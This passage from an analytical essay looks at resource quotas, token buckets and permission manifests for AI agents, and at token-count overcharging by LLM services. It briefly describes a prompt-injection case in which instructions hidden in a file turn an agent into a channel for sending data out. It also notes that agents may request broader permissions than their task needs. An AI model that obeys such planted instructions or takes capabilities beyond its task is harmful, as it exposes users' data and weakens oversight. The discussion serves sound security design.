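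Agent Contracts combine a quota with metering. They hold the coordinator responsible for how it divides the budget but don't penalise false claims, because Ye and Tan expect most agents to exist for only a single task.

### Token buckets

Network engineers have long used token buckets, which are quotas that refill, to limit traffic. A bucket gains credits at a steady rate until it is full, and each message uses some of them. A user can save up credits to send a burst, but can't exceed the refill rate for long.

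*QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. Each agent's refill is proportional to the estimated value of the data it has contributed to the network, up to the space left in its bucket. Agents don't declare their needs, so they can't exaggerate them, but the scheduler also can't give more to an agent with a hard task. The simulations measure fairness by how well each agent's allocation matches its contribution, whatever its task needs.

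In the default simulation, 500 agents share 1,000 tokens per round, and each agent's bucket holds at most 4. An agent with an average contribution earns 2 tokens a round, so its bucket fills after two idle rounds and it then earns nothing. Du and colleagues call this "spend to earn more" and present it as an advantage because it discourages hoarding. But it also gives an agent with nothing useful to do a reason to spend tokens on something nearly worthless, because otherwise it would lose them.

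The size of the bucket also determines which kinds of need it can serve. An agent that needs 2 tokens in every round gets everything it needs. An agent that needs 10 tokens in every fifth round has the same average need, but its bucket never holds more than 4. A larger bucket would help the second agent, though it would also let more agents make large demands at the same time. Du and colleagues say that bucket sizes typically correspond to subscription tiers. The owner can then pay for a larger bucket without convincing the provider that the agent needs it.

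### Asking for too many permissions

Mobile apps are the best-known example of software that declares which capabilities it needs. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues compared the permissions that 940 Android apps declared with the functions that their code could call. About a third of the apps declared at least one permission they had no use for. Felt and colleagues attributed much of this to poor documentation, which left developers unsure what permissions their apps needed. Developers also had an incentive to declare too much, as supercomputer users do with time limits, because an app that lacks a permission may fail in front of its users, while an unnecessary permission usually goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

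There is less evidence about AI agents' own requests, partly because developers usually set an agent's permissions before it starts. Those permissions are often broad. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary operating system, the agent often also gets general access to the network and the ability to start other programs. An attacker who hides instructions in one of the files could use the agent to send data elsewhere.

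AgenticOS is a proposed operating system that would tie an agent's capabilities to a declaration of what it intends to do. Before starting, the agent submits a manifest of the files it will read, the places it will write to, the internet domains it will contact and the tools it will use. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions needed for those actions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no function for contacting it, so even an agent under an attacker's control can't call one.

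The system checks that the agent's code uses nothing outside the manifest. Felt and colleagues tested the reverse, looking for declared permissions that the code didn't use. Zhao and colleagues want the system to grant only the minimum that the declared task requires, but they don't describe how it would recognise a manifest that lists more than the task needs. Their security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. If an agent writes its own manifest and adds network access just in case, the system may well grant it unless another policy forbids it. The proposal is a design without an implementation or any test of how agents would write manifests.

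AgenticOS accepts an agent's declaration when it arrives, then limits the agent to what it declared. This penalizes the agent for understating its needs but hardly at all for overstating them. When the agent later tries something risky, such as sending an email or deploying a program, the system asks a person to confirm. A reviewer can probably judge a particular email more easily than a general request for permission to send email, but still has to read it carefully, and many Claude Code users stop doing so.

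A provider could also take back permissions that an agent doesn't use. Since version 11, Android has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that users haven't opened for several months. Such a rule applies metering to capabilities and, like the search company's offer, rewards needless use. It can also take away a permission that an honest agent was keeping for a rare emergency.

### When the service declares what it used

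The roles reverse when a customer pays for a language model by the token. The service reports how many tokens it used, and the customer has to believe the report or dispute it.

Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues analysed this problem in their 2025 paper "Is Your LLM Overcharging You?" The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a service could report the word "migration" as two tokens when the model produced it as one, and the customer would see the same word. Velasco and colleagues show that a service can overcharge significantly in this way without raising suspicion, even if it has to reveal some details of how the model generated the text. They propose charging by the character, which removes the reason to misreport the tokens.

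That works only for text the customer can see. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and the service charges for it. In a 2025 paper on a system called CoIn, Guoheng Sun and colleagues propose that the service publish a cryptographic fingerprint of all the hidden tokens. An auditor can then ask to check a few of them, and the service can't change the rest afterwards. This is random inspection with a commitment, and it can expose tokens that the service invented but not real tokens that were unnecessary.
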